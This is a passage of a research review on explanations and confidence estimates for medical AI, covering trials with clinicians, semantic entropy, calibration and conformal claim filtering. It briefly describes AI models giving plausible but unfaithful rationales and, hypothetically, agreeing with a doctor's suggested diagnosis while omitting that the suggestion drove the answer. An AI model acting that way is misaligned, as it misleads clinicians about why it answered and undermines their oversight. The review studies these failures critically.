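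Participants in the ultrasound study differed widely, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of images before seeing explanations and 98% afterwards, while another went from 97% to 69%. Nicolson and colleagues found that nothing they knew about the participants beforehand, such as age or experience, predicted who would benefit. Participants' confidence also rose slightly with the explanations, from 3.33 to 3.39 on a five-point scale, but their accuracy did not improve significantly. Because there were only ten participants and they all completed the stages in the same order, practice could explain such a small change.

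### Reasons in words

Written explanations are easier to follow than heat maps and influence readers more, which can help or mislead them. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 people without medical training to tell melanoma from harmless moles in 12 photographs. The AI was right about ten and wrong about two. Participants saw its prediction and confidence alone, or with a heat map, similar images or a written explanation. The table gives the change in their accuracy in percentage points.

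| Shown to participants | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Explanations that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong, as one would expect if explanations simply made people follow the AI more often. The written explanations were also plausible without being faithful, at least by design, because an image classifier made the prediction and a separate language model, GPT-4V, then wrote the reasons for it. When the classifier mistook an unusual mole for melanoma, GPT-4V described the mole's shape and colour in terms of the standard signs of melanoma. Xu and colleagues found that the texts rarely included invented clinical signs but often cited signs that were only partly present or hard to see, which someone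 without training could hardly check.

These figures allow a rough test of the proposal to withhold explanations from doubtful predictions. Compared with the bare prediction, a written explanation raised lay readers' accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. These effects cancel out if the AI is right about 58% of the time. In the invented example of 1,000 predictions, the unflagged ones were right 90% of the time and the flagged ones 60%. If the effects depend only on whether the prediction is right, written explanations would raise accuracy by about 3.7 points on unflagged predictions and by almost nothing on flagged ones. Withholding them would therefore help only where the model was close to guessing.

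Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, who had to name skin diseases in their own words. MIT's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* reports that wrong advice did not mislead these doctors. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that their accuracy rose 25.8 points with the prediction alone and 17.7 points with a written explanation, a difference that was not significant. However, their confidence matched their accuracy better when they had the explanation.

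The physicians' resistance to bad advice may be partly an artefact of the task's difficulty. Without AI, their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could not have fallen by 21 points. The experienced radiologists reading mammograms started with much higher accuracy, so theirs could fall much further, and it did. Bad advice still affected the physicians. When the AI was wrong, both they and the lay participants did worse if they saw its suggestion before making their own decision.

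A newer trial found that written reasons improved diagnosis. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Those who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than unaided radiologists and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw GPT-4's standard answer. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors find and correct the model's errors.

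Seeing the reasoning probably wasn't the only cause of the 7.2-point gain. GPT-4's diagnoses were also right more often when it was prompted to reason step by step (80% of cases, compared with 75% for the standard answers), so radiologists who copied every answer would have gained five points without reading the reasoning. The step-by-step answers were also about three times as long (189 words to 63). After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for the length of the advice, the time doctors took and the length of their replies, the advantage over the standard answer shrank to 2.5 points. That adjustment may remove some of the real effect, because doctors who check reasoning carefully will take longer.

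### A warning about an odd apartment

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) tested a warning and an explanation in the same experiment. Participants recruited online estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a model that used only floor area and the number of bathrooms. Some saw only the predicted price. Others also saw the model's formula, which was a perfectly faithful explanation and added $350,000 for each bathroom.

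To test whether participants could detect errors, the experiments included a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. The model added $700,000 to its prediction for the second and third bathrooms, far more than a buyer would pay for them. In the first experiment, participants who could see the model's formula corrected this overestimate less than those who could not. The same happened in a second experiment with lower prices. In a third, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them correct the error less. This fits the result from dermatology that people are less likely to follow wrong predictions if they decide first.

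The fourth experiment had 800 participants and added the warning. Half of them saw a red message above each of two odd apartments, with a note that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and a request to take this into account.

- The message moved people's estimates away from the model's inflated prices, by roughly a third of a standard deviation.
- Among people who saw no message, the visible formula had an effect of about the same size in the wrong direction.
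- Among people who saw the message, the formula made no difference for one apartment. For the other, the harm was about half as large and no longer significant.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest that people overlooked the odd layout because the formula gave them so much to look at. If so, even a faithful explanation can make errors harder to catch, and a warning can largely remove this effect.

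However, the warning was an ideal one. The researchers wrote it themselves and showed it only for apartments that the model had overpriced, so there were no false alarms. An automatic check might have missed these apartments, since Nicora and colleagues' density check can overlook unusual combinations of ordinary values.

### Clinicians who see a score, or no prediction

*Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* quotes a radiologist who complained, "The software will never say that it doesn't know." Two recent experiments gave clinicians software that did show such a warning, or something close to one.

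In *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025) showed 28 clinicians breast ultrasound images with a model's diagnosis and, in the later stages, its probability for each possible diagnosis. When the top probability was below 90%, clinicians rated their trust in the model 0.16 points lower on the study's rating scale than when they saw no probability. They also agreed with the model less and took longer. Higher probabilities did not significantly raise trust, although the paper's abstract reports that they did.

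This looks like the caution a flag is meant to produce, but images with low probabilities were probably harder, and doctors might have hesitated over them anyway. It is also unclear whether the caution improved diagnosis. The results list a significant loss of accuracy of 1.5 points with high probabilities and a non-significant loss of 8.7 points with low ones. In the same analysis, the much larger loss would normally be the significant one, so the published figures may contain an error.

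The better evidence comes from a trial in which the model could abstain. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) again used cases of acute respiratory failure, this time with 259 clinicians. Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. One group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system withheld doubtful predictions and displayed the message "the model defers to you". Before starting, this second group had to confirm that a deferral did not mean the patient was free of the condition.

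These are the results for the conditions on which the system would abstain:

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Doubtful predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Unneeded treatments given (share of cases not needing treatment) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Needed treatments missed (share of cases needing treatment) | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated almost all the extra unneeded treatments, but missed treatments were as common as when clinicians saw the wrong predictions. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read a deferral as a sign that the condition was absent, or may have thought more readily of the conditions still on the screen. Missed treatment can be the more dangerous error in these patients. The finding also raises concern about COMPOSER, which sent nurses no alert when its result was "indeterminate".

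A real system would probably do worse. The researchers used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so the system withheld every wrong prediction, and only 11% of the predictions it withheld were right. No reliability estimate tested on patients' records comes close to that over a whole set of predictions. The comparison with unaided work is slightly weaker than the comparison between the two AI groups, because everyone did the unaided cases first.

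Experience with decision-support software may help. Abstention raised the rate of missed treatments by only 2 points among clinicians who had used such software before, compared with 13 among the rest. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the researchers did not design the trial to compare them. In *Learning to Trust* (2026), Li and Steyvers found that people who repeatedly see an AI's confidence ratings learn to correct for ratings that are too high or too low, mainly by learning from errors, which requires feedback. Although a hospital can eventually tell its staff which diagnoses were wrong, it can seldom tell them which explanations were unfaithful, so they have little chance to learn when to discount one.

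### "Reliability metadata"

Cabitza and Parimbelli (2026), in *Let XAI generate reliability metadata, not medical explanations*, argue that explainable AI (XAI) should give doctors "reliability metadata" instead of explanations. They write that a doctor deciding whether to follow a piece of advice needs to know how reliable it is, and that an explanation produced after the fact doesn't show this. Reliability metadata covers both the model as a whole and the individual case. Their examples are calibrated confidence scores, alerts for out-of-distribution patients, and relevant reference cases. The aim is to help doctors rely on the system more in some cases and less in others.

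The experiments support the criticism of explanations better than they support the proposed replacements. Heat maps did not protect clinicians from a biased model, and written explanations made lay people follow wrong predictions more often. But the dermatology experiment included two of the three replacements, the model's confidence and similar images, and neither prevented the harm. People who saw the model's confidence and no explanation still lost 14.6 points when the model was wrong, and people who also saw similar images lost 17.0. Those images all had the label the model predicted, so they could only confirm its answer. Reference cases might work better if they included similar-looking patients with a different diagnosis. The apartment experiment supports the third replacement, the out-of-distribution alert, but no trial with doctors does yet.

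One could reply to Cabitza and Parimbelli that staff can't tell what to check from a score without reasons. For example, the 93-year-old intensive-care patient's age and creatinine were outside the range of the training data. If her doctor learns only that the prediction has a reliability of 0.65, he has to reassess the whole case or ignore the number, whereas he can repeat the blood test if he learns that no training patient had creatinine as high as hers. Radiologists in Spitzer and colleagues' study did best with a full chain of reasoning, which is some evidence for this reply, although better advice explains part of their gain.

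The two positions are compatible if the system explains the warning rather than the prediction. The red message did this by showing people which features of the apartment were unusual. A density check can do the same automatically by listing a patient's out-of-range values. A local-fit check could show similar patients on whom the model had been wrong. But no group in the apartment experiment saw a warning without a reason, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the reason. A trial could test this by giving some doctors the warning alone and others the warning with its reason.

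### How many flags for each error?

In a hospital, staff would see flags all week, and not only for the length of an experiment. Their burden depends on the error rate *e*, the flag's sensitivity, and its specificity, which is the share of right predictions it leaves unflagged:

flags per real error = 1 + (1 − e)(1 − specificity) / (e × sensitivity).

Suppose a model makes 2,000 predictions a week and the flag's sensitivity is 80%.

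| Error rate | Specificity | Flags per week | Real errors among them | Flags per real error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 90% | 270 | 80 | 3.4 |
| 5% | 95% | 175 | 80 | 2.2 |
| 1% | 90% | 214 | 16 | 13.4 |
| 1% | 95% | 115 | 16 | 7.2 |

If each flag takes five minutes of work, the 270 flags in the first row take 22.5 hours a week. Cutting the model's error rate from 5% to 1% saves less than five of those hours, because 190 of the flags were false alarms and the better model produces slightly more of them (198).

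Staff will not correct every error they are shown, either. In the abstention trial, clinicians made the right decision 55% of the time when the model deferred. At that rate, they would correct 44 of the 80 flagged errors in the first row. But the system would also withhold 190 right predictions, and staff would get some of those cases wrong. If they would otherwise have accepted every prediction, they need to be right in at least 77% of these 190 cases for withholding to reduce the total number of errors. Unaided clinicians in the 2023 trial got 73% of diagnoses right, though they might do better on cases that the model also finds easy. Leaving flagged predictions on the screen would avoid these mistakes, but staff would again see the wrong predictions and tend to follow them.

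## Free-text medical answers: estimating confidence without a fixed list of outcomes

An intensive-care model chooses between two outcomes, and a hospital can score that choice by looking up similar patients whose outcomes it knows. A language model's written answer to a doctor's question is much harder to score. "Sotorasib targets KRAS G12C" and "It blocks the G12C form of the KRAS protein" are the same answer to a question about a cancer drug, but a program that compares wording would count them as different answers. A longer answer may contain a dozen claims, ten of them true, so it can't be scored as simply right or wrong. The density and local-fit checks also need the training data, which for a commercial language model is enormous and usually unavailable to the hospital.

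Most researchers have therefore used only the model's output. They ask the model the same question repeatedly and measure how much the answers differ, ask it how confident it is, or split the answer into claims and remove the doubtful ones.

### Semantic entropy

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) try to detect answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, which they call confabulations. In one example, a model asked the same question about sotorasib sometimes gave the right answer, G12C, and at other times answered G12D.

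Their method first asks the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary. A language model then compares the answers and puts two in the same group only if each implies the other. "Pneumonia" implies "a lung infection", but a lung infection need not be pneumonia, so those two answers go into different groups. Finally, the method computes the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread:

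semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ,

where pᵢ is the share of answers in group i. (The original version weights each answer by the probability the model gave it. This simpler version needs only the text and worked about as well.)

Suppose ten answers about sotorasib split 7, 2 and 1.

| Answer | Count | p | −p ln p |
|---|---|---|---|
| KRAS G12C | 7 | 0.7 | 0.25 |
| KRAS G12D | 2 | 0.2 | 0.32 |
| A different protein | 1 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
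| Total | 10 | 1 | 0.80 |

The entropy is about 0.80 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. Ten different answers would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30. A hospital that flagged anything above 0.5 would flag this question, even though the most common answer is right.

Now suppose that all ten answers are G12D. They form one group with p = 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy is 0, the lowest possible value. Ten right answers would also have an entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method does not catch errors a model makes consistently, for example because it learned a common misconception from its training data.

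Researchers tested semantic entropy on 30 combinations of question sets and open models from around 2023. It identified wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy computed on exact wordings. For longer texts, they split GPT-4's biographies of 21 people into 150 claims, had a model write questions that each claim would answer, and measured the entropy of new answers to those questions.

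The result depends heavily on how the answers are grouped. In one published example, the model answered a question about a launch date with "1998" and "1 October 1998", and the method treated these as a disagreement. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (2026) changed only the test for whether two answers match, and the average AUROC over 18 combinations of model and dataset rose from 0.610 to 0.726.

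### Errors that repeat

The blind spot matters more when more errors are consistent. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, asked open models general-knowledge and science questions and called an error self-consistent if 15 further samples all repeated it. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for detecting errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors, which is no better than guessing.

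The second result is nearly true by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. Two of their other findings are more informative. Methods that don't rely on agreement, including a classifier that uses the model's internal states, also did worse on these errors. And as models grew from about 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, varying errors became much rarer while self-consistent ones did not. Suppose a small model makes 300 varying errors and 100 consistent ones, and a larger model makes 50 varying errors and 100 consistent ones. A flag that caught every varying error would miss 25% of the small model's errors and 67% of the larger model's, although the larger model would make fewer errors overall.

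A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B had made a self-consistent one. Tan and colleagues added a classifier that uses a second model's internal states while that model processes the first model's answer, which raised the AUROC on self-consistent errors by 0.01 to 0.10 in every test. A hospital that rents a commercial model cannot access its internal states, but it could run an open model as the second one.

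### Semantic entropy on medical images

*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* recommends semantic entropy as a safety gate in clinical workflows. Wienholt, Caselitz and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination filtering in radiology vision-language models using discrete semantic entropy*, tested such a gate on 706 questions about medical images. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 answered each question 15 times, and the system rejected questions with entropy above 0.3. That threshold uses base-10 logarithms and equals about 0.69 nats, so the gate would reject the 7–2–1 split.

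The published percentages imply these counts:

| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Kept, right | 255 | 341 |
| Kept, wrong | 79 | 158 |
| Rejected, right | 110 | 46 |
| Rejected, wrong | 262 | 161 |
| Accuracy before filtering | 51.7% | 54.8% |
| Accuracy of kept answers | 76.3% | 68.3% |

(The paper gives 63.8% as the last figure for GPT-4.1, but its separate results for the two datasets, and its own figure for the improvement, imply 68.3%.)

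The filter caught 77% of GPT-4o's errors and 50% of GPT-4.1's. The newer model was slightly more accurate and much more consistent, so about twice the share of its errors passed the filter. This would be expected from Tan and colleagues' results, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

Much of the gain in accuracy came from rejecting the hardest kind of question. In the larger dataset, a quarter of the questions asked what was abnormal in the image, and the rest asked about the type of scan, its plane or the organ shown. GPT-4o correctly answered 14% of the abnormality questions and 70 to 82% of each other type. The filter rejected 114 of the 125 abnormality questions, and accuracy rose from 59% to 79%. Randomly keeping the same number of questions of each type would still have raised accuracy to about 73%. A rule against asking GPT-4o about abnormalities would therefore have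 achieved much of the gain without calculating entropy. For GPT-4.1, the filter kept 31 abnormality questions, and the model got 28 of them wrong.

Text-only results are also modest. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of about 0.65 to 0.77 on medical questions for small open models, compared with 0.75 to 0.88 on trivia. *Calibrated?* (2026), citing two earlier studies, calls semantic entropy the most consistently calibrated method for clinical questions. But *Mind the Gap* (2025) compared methods across medical specialties and question types and found none that worked well across all of them. *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning* reports that even for reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1, repeated answers to hard clinical problems agreed with each other far more often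 than they were correct.

### Asking the model how confident it is

Asking for a confidence score takes one extra question instead of ten or fifteen. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) gave six models 2,000 multiple-choice questions from Indian medical exams, 100 from each of 20 specialties. After each answer, they used a second prompt to show the model its answer and ask for a certainty score from 0 to 100.

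They measured calibration with the expected calibration error (ECE), which sorts answers into bands by stated confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = Σ (share of answers in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|.

Suppose a model outputs 90% confidence for 60 answers, of which 80% are right, and 60% confidence for 40 answers, of which 65% are right. Its ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

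| | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 |
| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 |

The average ECE across models ranged from 0.041 for skin disease to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine, so a single figure for medicine can hide a threefold difference between specialties. A model that always understated its confidence by ten percentage points would have an ECE of 0.10, so that value doesn't show that at least one in ten decisions is confidently wrong, which is how Boie and colleagues interpret it. Even a low ECE doesn't make confidence a good way to flag errors, since calibrated scores can still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones.

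Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026) used a more direct measure in *When Confidence Fails*. They took 500 questions from the same collection and counted wrong answers with a stated confidence of 80% or more. They then replaced the right option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer" and repeated the test.

| | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82.8% | 78.4% |
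| ECE | 0.040 | 0.119 |
| Confident errors (share of all answers) | 3.4% | 18.0% |
| Chose "insufficient information" after the removal | 19.2% | 38.2% |
| Confident errors after the removal | 18.6% | 42.8% |

With the original options, flagging every answer with confidence below 80% would have caught about 80% of GPT-5's errors but 17% of GPT-4o's. Since GPT-5's average confidence was 81%, this would probably have flagged many of its correct answers too.

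Tahermazandarani and colleagues conclude from the second test that confidence hardly responds to missing information. That conclusion is too strong for GPT-5. The model chose a wrong option 81% of the time, but its average confidence fell to 69%, and it was confident in fewer than a quarter of its errors. Also, the test removes only the right option and leaves the description of the patient intact, so if a model can identify the diagnosis, "insufficient information" may reasonably count as false. In free text, the model could have written the missing answer.

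*Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) uses psychiatric cases whose evidence arrives in stages, which is closer to practice. The most advanced models it tested were the most accurate, but they still often gave a diagnosis when they should have waited. Prompting them to be cautious made them withhold a diagnosis too often instead.

The best evidence on the newest models comes from outside medicine. *Frontier models need only one text* (2026) asked models to name the author of a text, an open question with a checkable answer. Claude Fable 5.2 named the wrong person with a confidence of 80% or more in 0.3% of its answers, and Claude Opus 5.5 did so in 0.4%. The rate was 3.1 to 3.3% for two Gemini 4 models and 5.1% for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. DeepSeek's average confidence was 43%, although it was right only 5% of the time. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a general test of slightly older models, found a similar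 spread, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.069 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 0.344 for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Stated confidence has therefore become quite informative in some models, but a hospital would have to check whether this holds for the model it uses.

The results for longer medical answers are much worse, though they come from older models. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, models including GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Grok answered patients' questions. Their stated certainty had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.124 at best), and they presented 88% of their most serious errors with high confidence. This may be partly because one number has to cover a whole answer, and it is unclear what that number should be if nine statements are right and the tenth gives the wrong dose.

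If a model's developer reveals token probabilities (the probability of each word or piece of a word), these can replace the confidence the model states. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* found them better calibrated than stated confidence on 2,487 multiple-choice questions, but for GPT-4o the Brier score, a measure of squared error, improved only from 0.10 to 0.09. In free text, token probabilities also reflect the choice of wording, the problem semantic entropy was meant to solve.

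### Removing doubtful claims

*Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) scores each claim in an answer separately. GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into claims. It then writes five alternative answers, and each claim's score is the number of alternatives that also contain that claim. The system deletes every claim that scores below a threshold and joins the rest into a shorter answer.

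To set the threshold, people label the claims in a sample of answers as true or false. For each answer, the researchers find the lowest threshold that would remove every false claim. If the highest-scoring false claim appeared in two alternatives, that answer needs a threshold of 3. Suppose nine labelled answers need thresholds of 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 3, 3, 4 and 5, and the target is for 80% of filtered answers to contain no false claim. As in conformal prediction, the method counts the new answer as a tenth case, so it uses the eighth-lowest threshold (10 × 0.8 = 8), which is 4.

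The guarantee is that a filtered answer will be free of false claims with a probability of at least 80%. This is stronger than saying that 80% of the claims are true, but it has limits:

- Like other conformal guarantees, it holds only on average over questions like those in the sample, so answers on rare or difficult subjects may do worse.
- "False" means whatever the people who labelled the sample counted as false.
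- An empty answer counts as a success.

The guarantee still holds when a model repeats the same error, but meeting it can require deleting true claims too. A false claim that appears in all five alternative answers gets the highest possible score, so it can only be removed by deleting the whole answer. If such claims are common in the sample, the threshold rises and more true claims fall below it. Deleting low-scoring claims raised the share of GPT-4's biographies with no false claims from about 25% to 80%, but removed roughly half the claims.

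In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) applied the idea to medical questions. When they asked GPT-3.5 how often people need a shingles vaccine, enforcing a 90% guarantee removed nearly the whole answer. A better scoring rule raised the share of claims kept under a 90% guarantee across their medical questions from 24% to 39%, which is still low. They also proposed letting the guarantee vary so that most answers keep at least 70% of their claims. The shingles answer then stayed almost intact, but its guarantee fell to 63%.

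A doctor can read a 63% guarantee as the estimated probability that the whole answer is free of false claims. These estimates were fairly accurate. Among answers with a stated probability between 70 and 80%, about 70 to 80% were free of false claims, and the method can extend this to chosen groups of questions, such as medical areas. But GPT-3.5 labelled the claims by comparing each one with a reference answer, and another language model had written many of the references. The percentages therefore measure agreement with those references more than medical truth.

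Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested the filter on models that receive reference documents with each question. When GPT-4 produced the labelled claims but a different model wrote the answers, the share of error-free answers could fall below the target, most clearly on mathematics problems, so a hospital that switched models would need to label a new sample. The share also dropped sharply when the researchers replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Setting the threshold on similarly altered data restored the target but left many more answers empty. A small model that checks claims against the documents did as well as language models that need over 100 times as much computation, which is encouraging for hospitals with small budgets. *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes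 the same trade-off between reliability and content when answers draw on several rounds of document searches.

### True claims that leave out the reason

All these scores concern whether an answer or a claim is true. Suppose a doctor writes, "I'm fairly sure this is a pulmonary embolism. What do you think?" The model agrees and cites the patient's fast heart rate, low oxygen and recent surgery. All three are in the chart, and the patient does have an embolism. Ten samples would probably agree, so the entropy would be zero. The stated confidence would rightly be high, and a claim filter with good scores would keep every sentence. But the doctor's suggestion may have decided the answer, and the model might have agreed just as readily if she had suggested pneumonia. If so, the rationale omits what produced the diagnosis, even though everything it says about the patient is true.

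Chen and colleagues also point out that a response can fail to answer the question even when every statement in it is correct. *An Information–Theoretic Model of Abduction for Detecting Hallucinations in Explanations* argues that a model can produce confident, low-entropy text that is still not a valid explanation.

Filtering out doubtful claims could make a rationale less faithful. Suppose a model misreads a potassium level of 4.1 as 6.1 and recommends urgent treatment because of it. Its rationale cites the misread value and two true but minor observations. A good filter deletes the false potassium claim. If the recommendation remains, the doctor sees only the two minor observations as support, without the claim that would have exposed the mistake. Marking the claim as doubtful instead of deleting it would avoid this and direct the doctor to the number to check.

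## Confidence in the explanation instead of the answer

An explanation can contain only true statements and still leave out what produced the answer. Some researchers have therefore tried to score the explanation itself. They ask a model to rate its confidence in its explanation, or collect several explanations of the same answer and measure how much they differ. The second approach applies the idea behind semantic entropy to explanations instead of answers. It assumes that an explanation is more likely to be faithful if the model gives it repeatedly.

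### Stated and sampled confidence in 2023

*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models* (Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju, 2023) was one of the first attempts to quantify uncertainty in a model's explanations. The study covered InstructGPT, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, with 100 questions sampled from each of five datasets, three of arithmetic word problems and two of commonsense questions, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. The models explained their answers either with a chain of thought or by ranking the question's words by importance.

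When the prompt asked for a confidence score, the average was 94.46%. For a problem about peaches, the model gave 100% to each of its three steps and to the answer. Scores that hardly vary can't separate good explanations from bad ones. The chain-of-thought prompt also defined 80% confidence as being 80% certain that the reasoning is correct, but correct reasoning isn't necessarily faithful. By that definition, correct arithmetic deserves 100% even if the model recalled the answer from its training data and then wrote steps to match.

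The sampled scores came from ten rewordings of each question, or from five answers to the original wording. To compare two chains of thought, Tanneru and colleagues used a language model that checks whether two steps imply each other:

agreement = (steps in A with a match in B + steps in B with a match in A) / (steps in A + steps in B).

If chain A has three steps and chain B has two, and two steps match, the agreement is (2 + 2)/5 = 0.8. The confidence score is the average agreement with the original chain.

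Tanneru and colleagues concluded that more consistent explanations are more faithful, but neither of their tests supports this well. For the word rankings, they replaced the top words with synonyms and checked whether the synonyms took the same places in a new ranking. This test also measures consistency, and they scored it with the same rank-agreement formula they used for confidence. A model that always ranked nouns first would score well on both confidence and faithfulness, even if it had used other words to reach its answer.

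For chains of thought, the researchers used a test called early answering, which cuts the chain short after each step and asks the model for an answer. If the model already gives its final answer after the first step or two, the later steps were probably unnecessary, and the test counts the chain as less faithful. The researchers had only an average for each dataset, so the comparison has just five data points, one of which did not fit the trend. The type of question may also have affected the results. A model that guesses early on a yes-or-no question will match its final answer about half the time by chance, which is much less likely when the answer is a number.

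They also reported that right answers come with more consistent chains than wrong ones, but in their significance tests this held in none of ten comparisons for GPT-3.5 and in four of ten for InstructGPT, all four on arithmetic.

### Explanations as graphs

The agreement formula ignores how steps connect, so two chains with the same steps in a different order get a perfect score. Da, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Uncertainty of LLM Explanations*, turn each explanation into a graph instead:

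1. The model lists the sub-questions it needs to answer. To work out the season in Canada when it is summer in Australia, it might ask where each country is and how the Earth's tilt affects the seasons.
2. It answers each sub-question.
3. It links the answers into a graph that runs from the original question to the conclusion. The sub-questions are the links.

(The example in their prompt reasons correctly that opposite hemispheres have opposite seasons, then concludes that it is summer in Canada.)

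The researchers do this ten times for each question and measure the distance between every two graphs. An algorithm pairs up the parts of the two graphs as cheaply as possible. Pairing two parts costs more the less similar their meanings are, and a part left without a partner costs more the less it resembles the rest of its own graph. The uncertainty score is the variance of the distances:

U = Var(dᵢⱼ),

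where dᵢⱼ is the distance between graphs i and j.

Variance is an odd choice here because a more consistent set of explanations can get a higher uncertainty score. If three explanations are completely different and each pair of graphs is 2 units apart, the variance of the distances is 0. If two of the explanations were identical, the distances would be 0, 2 and 2, and the variance would be about 0.89. (Counting each graph's zero distance to itself changes the figures to 0.89 and 0.99 but not the order.) The average distance would not have this problem.

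Da and colleagues also used early answering as their reference for faithfulness. For an explanation with *n* steps,

faithfulness = 1 − (number of cut-off points at which the model already gives its final answer) / n.

If a model reaches its final answer at the third of four steps and keeps it, the score is 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. The complete explanation normally leads to the final answer, so the score rarely exceeds 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two steps and 0.9 for ten. Long explanations can therefore look more faithful just because they are long. Easy questions can make faithful explanations look unfaithful. A model that can add 48 and 24 immediately scores low even if its explanation shows exactly the calculation it did.

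A good uncertainty score should have a negative correlation with faithfulness. These are the correlations for the graph method:

| | GPT-4o mini | DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3 8B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes/no questions | −0.03 | −0.29 | −0.14 | −0.24 | 0.01 |
| Arithmetic | −0.35 | −0.22 | −0.43 | −0.14 | 0.12 |

Da and colleagues' method had the most negative correlation in only six of these ten cases, although they write that it consistently outperforms the alternatives. Even the best result, −0.43, accounts for less than a fifth of the variation in faithfulness. Da and colleagues attribute the poor results for Phi-4 and Llama 3 8B to the difficulty those models had producing valid graphs. The graphs come from a special series of prompts, so they may not reflect how the model answers when a doctor just asks it a question.

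A different test of faithfulness might have given different results. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) finds that accepted tests can rank two explanations of the same output in opposite orders. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a doctoral thesis, calls validating such tests an open problem.

### A guarantee about words in the question

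*Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models for Question Answering* (Li and Huai, 2025) offers a statistical guarantee, using a method related to conformal prediction. Each explanation is a set of words from the question. The model gives each word an importance score from 0 to 1, and the set contains every word that scores at least 1 − λ, so raising λ makes the set larger.

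Human annotators have marked the words they consider essential. The loss for a question is the share of these words that the set leaves out. Suppose a question describes a footballer's injury, and the annotators marked "lateral", which the model scores 0.4, "knee" (0.7), "tackled" (0.9) and "twisting" (0.8). With λ = 0.35, the set includes only words that score at least 0.65, so it leaves out "lateral" and the loss is 1/4.

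To choose λ, the method takes *n* annotated questions and finds the smallest value for which

average loss ≤ α − (1 − α)/n,

where α is the highest acceptable average loss. With 99 questions and α = 0.45, the average loss has to be 0.444 or lower. The guarantee is that the set for a new question will, on average, contain at least a share 1 − α of the marked words. As with other conformal methods, the new question must be exchangeable with the annotated ones.

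Li and Huai tested this on two collections of medical questions with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and the guarantee held. With α = 0.45, Gemini's average loss was 0.44 on one collection, and its sets contained about three words on the other. But α = 0.45 allows the set to miss nearly half of the marked words, and their other setting, α = 0.8, allows it to miss four fifths. The loss doesn't penalise unnecessary words, so a set containing the whole question would have a loss of 0. The guarantee would still hold if the importance scores were random, but the sets would be larger.

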